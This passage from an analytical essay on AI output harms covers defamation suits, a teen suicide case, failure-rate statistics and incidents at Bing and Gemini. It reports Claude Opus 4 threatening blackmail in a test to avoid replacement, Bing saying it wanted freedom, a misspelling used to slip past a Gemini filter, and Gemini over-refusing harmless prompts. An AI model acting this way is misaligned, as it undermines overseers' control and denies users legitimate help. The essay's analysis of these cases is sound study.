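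Adams was ruling on a Delaware suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. Starbuck listed 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including false claims that he had been convicted of assault and had sexually abused a minor. Adams held that a plaintiff in Delaware does not have to show that any reader believed the statement, but Starbuck still has to show that someone other than himself received it.

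His main evidence of an audience is odd. He says that Google's chatbot admitted to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe this one statement from a system he accused of constant fabrication. Adams let the claim stand because, at this early stage, a Delaware judge asks only whether an allegation is possible. It seems very likely that the chatbot made the number up. A language model doesn't ordinarily have access to records of what it has told other people. Starbuck also says that two people asked him about accusations they had seen, which is more ordinary evidence, though he will probably have to identify them. (He had earlier sued Meta over a similar falsehood and dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).)

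Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has much better evidence that people relied on an output. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers told the company they had backed out after Google searches suggested it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. The government had never sued the company. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive told them the claim was false.

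The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes this case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost business. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. These are the plaintiff's own figures, and they far exceed the value of the one contract just described. The January 2026 ruling settled only which court would hear the case, after Google missed a deadline to move it to federal court.

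Wolf River's case doesn't fit neatly into one class. The false statement was about the company, as in defamation, but the company lost money because other people relied on the statement. Anyone classifying such a case has to ask separately who believed the output and who was harmed.

European data protection law can apply to an output much earlier in the chain. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. The answer falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons, and mixed this with correct details such as his home town. The man feared that somebody might believe it, but noyb did not need to find anyone who had, because it relied on the rule that companies must keep personal data accurate. A company can break that rule without causing any provable loss. The output plainly distressed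 the man, but it is doubtful whether it had yet harmed his reputation under Feinberg's definition.

### How much does a disclaimer do?

OpenAI's warnings helped its defense against Walters. Evidence gathered before the ruling, including expert testimony that Walters did not rebut, established which disclaimers the journalist had seen, so the court could consider the warnings together with how he had reacted.

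Google used the same argument against Starbuck, but Adams refused to rule on it without evidence of what the warnings said, how prominent they were and who saw them. This seems right, because whether a warning works depends on how it affects readers' beliefs, and a company can't show that just by stating that it had one.

The Munich Regional Court rejected a similar defence on 28 May 2026. The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. Two Munich publishers found that the summaries falsely linked them to scams. The searches included the word "scam", but UTS (2026) notes that Google's autocomplete had suggested adding it, so it would be hard to call this a provoked output.

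Google argued that users could check the sources through the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Richard Connor reports for the German broadcaster DW that the judges found nothing in the text to indicate that it might be unreliable, and treated the overview as a self-contained statement. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* adds that the system had combined material from several pages into a structure that none of them contained. On the court's reasoning, this made the overview Google's own answer rather than a list of other people's answers.

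The order forbids Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. The ruling is preliminary and does not award compensation for lost business. Getting such an order would not normally require the publishers to produce a customer who had relied on the summary.

Links can make the problem worse. A reader who sees several links under a statement has some reason to think that at least one of them supports it, and most readers won't open them all. Wolf River alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim about a lawsuit.

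Air Canada tried a similar defence, pointing out that another page of its website gave the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. In Norway, noyb argues that a small warning cannot excuse a company from its duty to keep personal data accurate.

Walters is the only one of these cases in which a disclaimer clearly helped the company, and the person who read the output there didn't believe it anyway. A warning protects a company better against claims by the person who received the warning than against claims by someone the output is about. Even against the recipient, a company can't usefully warn people not to believe a service that it also tells them to rely on.

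### What could the company have foreseen?

Every developer of a language model knows that the model will produce some false statements. If that knowledge were enough for liability, almost any release would be negligent. Walters came close to arguing that it was enough, saying that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it hallucinated. The Georgia court was not persuaded, and found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

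That reasoning becomes weaker once somebody has complained. Starbuck says he contacted Google publicly in December 2023 and that its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 outputs came after those letters. Because the two sides treat him as a public figure for now, he must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning the people responsible knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A letter identifying the false claims would be useful evidence, although the judge had not seen the contents of his letters.

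The Munich publishers had also sent Google a formal warning. A search on 10 February 2026, after the warning, still returned a similar summary. By then Google could have foreseen this specific falsehood, even if it might have struggled to remove it because a model can express the same false claim in many ways.

The Raine family's suit raises a harder question about foreseeability. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. In the complaint, as quoted by the Daily Journal, their lawyer called the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

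*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents accuse OpenAI of selling a product less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Their case therefore concerns a kind of conversation that OpenAI could have planned for, and they do not have to show that it could have predicted any particular sentence. This test seems more sensible than asking whether the developer foresaw the exact words, since no developer ever does. It is also fairly demanding, because people will ask a popular chatbot about almost every dangerous subject.

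OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use.

The number of referrals alone doesn't settle much, because a chatbot could recommend a helpline 100 times and still make things worse in the rest of the conversation. The argument about earlier risk factors is more serious, because it concerns what would have happened without ChatGPT. But a company with a huge number of users can foresee that some of them will already be suicidal, and an output that is harmless to most people may be dangerous to them.

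The idea of reliance also fits the Raine case poorly. A user who asks for a drug dose relies on a fact, but someone in a long, emotional conversation may be influenced without believing any particular false statement. A factual error rate would not measure this sort of harm.

More such suits have followed. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 of them and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in The San Francisco Focal, a small local site. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported the same day that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. In April a federal judge had declined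 to halt a related suit. According to Courthouse News, he was deciding only whether it could run alongside a similar state case and did not rule on who was to blame.

### Harms with no identifiable victim

One objection to the whole approach so far is that it requires an identifiable victim. The chain ends with a particular person who is worse off, and courts generally want to know who that is. But Galactica's critics mainly feared that it would pollute the scientific literature, and others worry that people will stop trusting what they read. Nobody can identify the reader whom one invented citation injured, so under this approach these problems would not count as harms, however large they grew.

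A false output can have real victims even when no one can identify them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a false citation spreads through several papers and wastes ten minutes for each of 60,000 readers, or 10,000 hours in total. No reader would sue over ten minutes, but each has suffered a small setback. Feinberg accounted for such cases by comparing them with air pollution, where one car's exhaust may hurt nobody but the exhaust of a whole city does.

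The OECD's definitions also allow for this. Perset and Aranda include harm to communities and society, and their definition covers a "series of events" so that small incidents can add up to a serious one. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* acknowledges that some harms are harder to quantify than others.

Invented citations are one form of pollution that courts have already seen. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) discusses Mata v. Avianca, in which a US court penalised two lawyers and their firm for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers were easy to identify, but the time wasted in all such cases is spread thinly across judges and opponents. Popchanovska and colleagues also cite research in which general-purpose models hallucinated in 58% to 88% of their answers to verifiable questions about US federal cases. Those rates come from older models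 and measure errors rather than damage. They show that models could produce many false citations, but not how many reached a court.

The reply shows that diffuse harm can count as harm, but not that any particular diffuse harm has happened. Someone who says that a model is polluting the literature should be able to estimate how many false citations get into papers and how much they harm readers. Without those estimates, the claim can't be disproved, and a developer can't tell whether a change has helped.

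Lost trust is even harder to classify, because losing trust is sometimes good. If people trust a chatbot's medical answers more than its accuracy deserves, a public failure that makes them more careful may prevent injuries. Lost trust becomes a harm when it spreads to things that deserve trust, for example if a patient who has seen one absurd chatbot answer also stops believing the pharmacist.

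## What does one bad output show about a model?

A genuine screenshot proves only that a model can produce an output, because it did so once. Nobody can estimate how much harm that kind of output does without also knowing how often the model produces it, which a screenshot can't show.

One invented citation disproves a claim that a system never invents citations, and one strange answer can lead engineers to a fault that affects thousands of other answers. But people usually share screenshots to argue that a model is unreliable or dangerous in general, and they need a failure rate to show that.

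### Glue and rocks

Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and users soon posted absurd ones. One recommended mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Another, which Fortune (2024) also quotes, said that "eating the right rocks can be good for you". A reporter for Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reproduced the rocks answer, which suggested eating one to three a day. A Google spokesperson replied that the examples came from "very uncommon queries" and did not represent most people's experience.

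Google gave a fuller explanation at the end of the month in *AI Overviews*. AI Overviews run a search and then have a model summarise the pages found. Google said the summaries therefore rarely made things up. It said errors usually occurred because the system had misread the query or a page, or because nobody had written anything good on the subject.

The rocks answer was an example of the last problem. Almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and almost no web page discussed the question seriously. But The Onion, a satirical newspaper, had published a joke article about it, and a geological software company had republished the article on its website. The system found that page and summarised it accurately. The glue answer came from a sarcastic post on a discussion forum.

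Google made more than a dozen changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and forum posts, and stopped showing overviews for some types of queries where they had not helped.

The screenshots were quite good evidence of why AI Overviews failed, though they couldn't show how often it did. The spokesperson was right that the queries were uncommon, but this was only partly reassuring. A system that mistakes a joke about eating rocks for advice when it can find nothing better could make the same mistake when someone asks a serious question about an obscure illness. Google seems to have accepted this, since it changed how the system handles satire and forums in general.

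### One in seven million

Google also reported that it had found overviews that broke its content policies for fewer than one in 7 million "unique queries". This rate doesn't fully answer the critics because it covers only overviews that were potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules. An overview that gave the wrong year for a battle would not count. It isn't clear whether the glue answer counted, since Google described it only as "less-than-helpful advice".

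The phrase "unique queries" presumably means that Google counted each distinct query once, however many people typed it, so a bad answer that a million people saw would count no more than one that a single person saw. The figure also covers only the violations that Google found. The post mentions feedback and outside reports but doesn't say that anyone checked a random sample for this purpose, so the figure may leave out violations that nobody noticed or reported.

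Most people were complaining about accuracy. Google said only that AI Overviews were about as accurate in its tests as featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a web page above the search results. It gave no percentage for either.

### Fakes, cropping and reruns

Google said that a very large number of the screenshots were forged, including some about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. Platformer agreed that many of the most viral ones were fake but thought this hardly mattered, because any other screenshot is believable when a search engine recommends eating rocks. That seems too dismissive, because some of the forgeries gave much more dangerous advice than the genuine examples. Anyone judging how harmful the feature was needed to know which were which.

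Google suggested that people who saw a suspicious screenshot run the search themselves. Getting the same answer can confirm the screenshot, but getting a different one is only weak evidence that it was faked. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (a 2026 article syndicated from The New York Times) notes that two identical searches seconds apart can produce one right answer and one wrong one. If a bad answer comes up in 5% of runs, a person who checks once will miss it 95% of the time. Google was also removing bad overviews that week, so a genuine one might have disappeared before anyone checked.

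*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most probable wording, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. Qwen2.5-7B also gave harmful answers to 1.6% on one try, but to only 63.9% over 10,000 tries. A critic who posts the worst of 10,000 answers and a developer who reruns the prompt once and gets a refusal may both be reporting honestly on the same model.

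A screenshot can also leave out what caused the output, such as the earlier conversation, the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) or the model version. A screenshot of Tay's reply without the user's "repeat after me" would have made the repeated words look like Tay's own opinion.

Even a complete and genuine screenshot is a selected example. People post the answer about glue and leave out the ordinary answers that came before it, and other users then share the strangest posts they see.

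### A hundred failures a day

Suppose a model gives 100 million answers a day, and a tester checks 10,000 answers chosen at random. The table shows the expected number of failures each day and the chance that the tester finds at least one.

| True failure rate | Failures per day | Chance that 10,000 tests find one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 1% |
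| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 0.01% |

If a model fails once per million answers and gives the public 100 million answers a day, it produces about 100 bad outputs daily. A developer who tests 10,000 answers has about a 99% chance of finding none. Users can therefore post real failures every day even when the developer truthfully reports that its tests were clean.

The model in the bottom row is 10,000 times more reliable than the one in the top row, yet it is almost certain to fail at least once in a week. If somebody posts each model's worst output every week, there will be bad screenshots of both, so one screenshot is almost no help in telling them apart.

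A series of random tests with no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million answers a day, that still allows up to about 30,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

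The rule also assumes that the tests resemble what people will ask and that the tester recognises failures. Google had tested AI Overviews on samples of typical queries before launch, but such samples would rarely include a question about eating rocks.

Researchers have found ways to estimate rare failures without millions of tests. Angell and colleagues make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, draw answers from the copy, and correct for the alteration:

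estimated rate = average of h × (p/q)

Here h is 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p is the probability that the original model would write that answer, and q is the probability that the altered copy would. If the copy is 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, this method could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary tests would usually find no failures. But the same study also found that rewording a request, with no intent to trick the model, could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude. A precise rate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another.

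*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, mostly at Anthropic) describes a way to predict failures across many prompts from a smaller test. The researchers measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad output, tracked how the highest probabilities rose as they added prompts, and extended the trend. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts can help a developer decide whether to launch, but an error of a factor of ten could mean 1,000 failures a day instead of a predicted 100.

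### How often are AI Overviews wrong?

About two years after AI Overviews gave the answers about glue and rocks, the AI startup Oumi tested the feature's accuracy at the request of The New York Times. Oumi ran searches based on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. According to the Miami Herald article, the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model behind them.

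Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching". The second objection is stronger, because nobody knows whether the 9% error rate is higher or lower than the rate on everyday searches. Google could measure the everyday rate but has not published a figure.

The article multiplied the error rate by Google's more than five trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. But this assumes that every search produces an overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for only 13.7%. At that rate, the estimate falls to about 7 million an hour. This is rough, because trending searches aren't typical, but the original figure is probably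 several times too high.

Xu and colleagues also split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the pages that Google had cited. Those pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, including 4.1% that they contradicted. In a similar check, Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that about a third of claims were unsupported. Oumi used harder questions and compared each claim with the particular passage that Google had linked to, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

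Neither check tests whether a claim is true, because the cited page may be wrong or may not support a claim that is true. The advice to eat rocks would have passed, because the page that Google linked to did recommend it.

Results for other systems vary just as widely. According to the Miami Herald article, Gemini 3, the model behind the newer overviews, gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's tests without search. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a 2025 BBC study in which more than half of chatbots' answers about the news contained significant errors.

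| Reported in | What the testers checked | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Webb | Answers to 1,609 hard factual questions | 9% wrong |
| Webb | 4,876 claims in those answers | 33% without support in the linked passages |
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims from trending searches | 11% without support on the cited pages |
| Miami Herald | Gemini 3 without search | 28% incorrect |
| Stokel-Walker | Chatbots' answers about the news | Over 50% with significant errors |

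A model's hallucination rate depends on the set of questions, the definition of failure and the version of the system, so no single rate describes a model, let alone AI in general. Measured rates are still far better evidence than screenshots, because the testers chose the questions before seeing the answers.

### Did the user provoke it?

Developers often respond to a bad output by blaming the person who obtained it. One long argument of this kind began in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Its complaint included an exhibit of ChatGPT outputs that reproduced Times articles almost word for word.

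OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the New York Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) quotes the company's claim that the results were "highly anomalous" and took "tens of thousands of attempts", a bug and deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not accuse the Times of breaking any anti-hacking law. The Times answered that the opening words or sentences of an article were enough to make the model produce the rest, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

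Both sides could be right, because they were arguing about different things. If a user types the first sentence of an article and the model supplies the next ten without looking them up, that is good evidence that OpenAI trained the model on the article and that the model can reproduce it, whether it took one attempt or 50,000. But if the question is whether readers use ChatGPT instead of paying for the Times, the number of attempts matters a great deal, because ordinary readers won't make 50,000.

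Answering that question required looking at ordinary conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that in late 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, partly because they bore on OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated the evidence. OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the logs, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's October 2026 brief. At that rate of 1.2 per million, a sample of 10,000 chats would almost certainly have contained none.

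The figure supports OpenAI's point that such outputs are rare, but the publishers dispute the sample. In July 2026 they asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, and Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of deleting logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes a March 2026 order for another 88 million logs, from before OpenAI added a filter to block copied text. A count of chats from after the filter can't show how often the model copied text before the filter was added.

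Microsoft found that 59,545 of 8.2 million chats with its Copilot chatbot had at least 16 words in common with the publishers' news content, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*. That is about 7,300 per million, or 6,000 times OpenAI's rate. But the chats were not a random sample, since each one mentioned a publisher's website, and the count included any 16 matching words from articles that Copilot had drawn on for its answers. The two rates are therefore almost no use for judging which chatbot copies more. In November 2026 the judge had not yet decided whether training on the articles was lawful, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

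Provocation is a fair excuse when a critic presents a provoked output as typical, or when the user supplied most of the offensive content. The excuse is stronger if the output took unusual effort to get, as Bing's strangest replies did, and could hurt only the person who asked for it.

The excuse that a user provoked the output is much weaker when somebody else suffers. Users deliberately asked Grok for sexualised images of real people, but the people in the images had done nothing to provoke them. The excuse also fails when the developer has promised to resist provocation. A safeguard against giving instructions for making a weapon exists because some people will try to get them, so a developer cannot defend its failure by saying that only such people succeeded. Nor can a developer dismiss an ordinary request as an attack, as LeCun did when he accused Galactica's critics of misusing it.

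Sometimes one person manipulates the system and another reads the output. The Miami Herald article describes how Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, wrote a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship he had made up. A day later, Google's search listed him first. Google said that most such examples were "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". That is probably true of this search, but a seller of fake medicine could use the same trick on a search that sick people do make.

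### When the developer publishes the bad output

Developers also try to make their own models misbehave and publish the results. In May 2025 Anthropic reported such a test of its model Claude Opus 4. The testers had the model play an assistant at an invented company and gave it invented emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In most runs the model threatened to expose the affair if it was replaced. The testers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement.

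Many headlines shortened this to an AI that blackmails engineers who try to shut it down. Readers had to read the article itself to learn that the engineer and the affair were fictional.

A more careful statement would be that the model usually attempted blackmail in a fictional scenario its testers designed to make blackmail tempting, and that the test did not measure how often this would happen in ordinary use. Ideally, the statement would also include how many other scenarios the testers tried first, since they can select a dramatic result just as a user can select a screenshot.

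The high rate in the test is easy to mistake for the rate in use. The rate in use is how often a similar situation arises multiplied by how often the model misbehaves when it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 10 million resembles the scenario and that the model attempts blackmail in 80% of those. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean eight attempts daily. A headline implying that the model attempts blackmail in 80% of all conversations would be wrong by a factor of ten million, but eight attempts a day would still be a serious problem.

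The result therefore deserves attention even though the test was contrived. Few people in 2025 had given a model control of a company's email, so a developer that waited for evidence from ordinary use would have learned about the problem only after it had harmed someone. The model may also have treated the emails as fiction, and nobody can be sure whether it would behave better or worse if it treated them as real.

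Published tests are a poor basis for comparing companies, though, because a developer that looks hard for bad behaviour and reports it will get alarming headlines that a competitor running no such tests avoids.

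## Should the developer withdraw the system, restrict it or leave it running?

A developer often has to respond to a bad output before anyone has measured how often it occurs. Leaving the system running exposes more people to the fault, while withdrawing it also takes it away from everyone who was using it without trouble. Most of the practical options fall between these two.

### The available actions

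The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a developer that runs the model on its own computers and has prepared for the action.

| Action | How it works | Speed | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | The deployer rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives with every prompt | Minutes to hours | Answers to unrelated questions |
| Filter | A second program checks prompts or outputs and blocks those it flags | Hours to days | Harmless requests that look like harmful ones |
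| Limit use | The deployer caps the length of chats, the number of prompts or the number of users | Hours | Legitimate heavy use |
| Disable a feature | The deployer switches off one function, such as image generation | Minutes to hours | Everything people did with that function |
| Roll back | The developer restores an earlier version | Hours to days | Improvements made since, and software that relies on them |
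| Retrain | The developer adjusts the numbers inside the model, using new examples or ratings | Weeks to months | Behaviour that nobody meant to change |
| Withdraw | The developer shuts off all access | Minutes to hours | Every service that depends on the model |

A company that rents another firm's model can usually take any of these steps for its own service except retraining. It can roll back only if the developer still offers the old version.

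A new system prompt is quick to write but unreliable, because it influences the model's output without strictly constraining it. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the Bing chatbot received its standing instructions together with the user's prompt, the recent conversation and the top search results. In a long chat, the instructions were a small part of this input.

A filter works even when the model ignores its instructions. Bing's filters checked both prompts and responses, and could withhold an answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search. But filters and topic limits can also remove good answers, including true ones that embarrass the deployer. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov that contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Within two days the chatbot had stopped answering some political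 questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

Rollback needs a good earlier version, so it rarely helps with a first release. OpenAI had one to return to when GPT-4o became too flattering in 2025. Rollback is harder for agents, which take actions as well as write text. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested rollback procedure that also covers the agent's stored memory and the versions of its tools. Even then, rollback can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending emails.

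Retraining comes closest to repairing the model itself, but it usually makes a bad output less likely without removing the model's ability to produce it. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), which proposes how developers should respond to dangerous faults, makes this point about training on human ratings.

Full withdrawal does the most damage to people who rely on a model. *Deployment Corrections* warns that it can break customers' applications, and in some industries could lead to deaths. Developers should therefore agree on backup systems with critical customers in advance, and be able to keep their access open while closing it to others. *AI Debris* (2026) also points out that biased decisions and ways of working that depend on a system can outlast its withdrawal.

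Developers sometimes withdraw a model only because they can't impose a narrower restriction in time. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a security concern rather than an embarrassing output. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Full access returned on 1 July.

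### Published weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. Once they do, most of the table no longer applies. Someone with a copy can run the model on their own computer, write their own system prompt and leave out the filters. The developer can delete the original file, release a corrected version or sue people who break the licence, but existing copies still work as before.

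People also modify their copies and pass them on. Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt AI systems, that such systems are hard to stop partly because capabilities persist in copied and retrained models. Meta could close the Galactica demo quickly, but it couldn't recall the model.

*Deployment Corrections* also treats the theft of weights as irreversible. It describes a hypothetical case in which one company's weights leak and attackers use the leaked model to devise prompts that defeat the filters on another company's model. The second company then has to withdraw its model, which had worked safely for six months.

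Publishing a model's weights is useful because outsiders can study the model and repair it themselves. But the developer has to look for serious faults before release, because it won't be able to restrict the model later.

### Bing, February 2023

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, to people from a waiting list on 7 February 2023. When Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter for the Associated Press, tested it, the chatbot complained about news coverage of its errors. It called him ugly, short and overweight, then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023).

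The most famous conversation, on 14 February, lasted two hours. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, described it and published the transcript in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). He asked Bing about its rules, then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of their personality that people hide, and encouraged it to be "as unfiltered as possible". Bing replied that it was tired of being controlled by its team and wanted to be free and alive. When he pressed further, it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes. After Roose had read that message, a filter replaced it with an error notice.

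About an hour into the conversation, Bing called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name, told Roose that it loved him, and insisted that he was unhappily married. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then declared its love again. Roose admitted that he had pushed Bing out of its comfort zone. His prompting explains the responses about a shadow self, but he hadn't asked for the declarations of love and had tried to stop them.

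Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes matched the user's tone. The transcript fits both explanations, since the "I want to be free" reply answered Roose's sixteenth message and he had invited that tone.

On 17 February Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Under this cap Roose's session would have ended just after he asked to see Bing's rules. Microsoft said only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, but this is a poor guide to how many people the cap affected, because five turns make only ten messages. It also said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, but gave no percentage.

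The cap was crude because it cut off long chats about holiday plans and didn't stop anyone from opening with the question about Jung. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings.

Users complained, and within five days Microsoft had raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to its announcement in *The new Bing and Edge*. The limits reached 20 and 200 in March and 30 and 300 on 1 June, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*. By March, then, a conversation could again reach a sixteenth message, as Roose's had, so Microsoft must have been relying on something other than the cap, which had given its engineers time to make other changes. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* credits changes behind the scenes, including tags that helped the model keep track of who had written what.

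### Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. On 21 February users began sharing pictures that were plainly wrong about history. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* describes one user who asked for a "1943 German Solidier", misspelling "soldier" to get past a filter, and received Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniform. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) lists Black founding fathers, a female pope, and gay couples in answer to requests for straight ones. The soldier images were provoked, but people could get the others with ordinary requests.

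Google apologised that day and promised to improve the pictures immediately. The next day it paused the generation of all images of people, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024). The rest of Gemini remained available.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained the fault on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for football players, for example, but had not allowed for requests where a range would be wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* adds that Gemini rewrote users' prompts to make the pictures more diverse. The fault therefore came from an earlier attempt to prevent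 pictures that lacked diversity.

On 26 February Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have the feature back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks" (Faus, 2024, *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks*). Google began to restore images of people six months later, in August, for paying subscribers and in English only. It had replaced the image model, Imagen 2, with Imagen 3. *New in Gemini* also cited better test sets, attempts by testers to make the system fail, and clear product principles. Gemini still would not draw photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of minors. Free users started to get the feature in early 2025, about a year after the pause, according to Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*.

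Google did not explain the delay. If the rewritten prompts were the main cause, it could probably have switched off the rewriting within hours. But a request for a doctor might then have produced the same sort of person every time. Teaching a system when variety is appropriate, and checking this across many kinds of request, takes much longer.

### Learning from public use

Microsoft defended the Bing launch by saying it needed the public to find such faults. It wrote in its post on the first week that the work "can't be done solely in the lab". Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that conversations like his "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

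Laboratory tests can miss rare faults. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, said that the strange conversations were "a handful" among about a million tester previews. If a fault appears in five conversations out of a million, a laboratory that runs 10,000 typical conversations has about a 5% chance of seeing it.

But testers can deliberately hold unusual conversations. Bing's fault was rare mainly because few people chatted for that long about personal subjects, and one employee could have typed sixteen messages in an evening. Microsoft admitted that its internal testing wouldn't typically include such long sessions. By April 2023 it was describing an automated test in which one program played the user and held whole conversations with Bing, and GPT-4 then labelled the harmful ones. A developer can run that test before launch as well as after.

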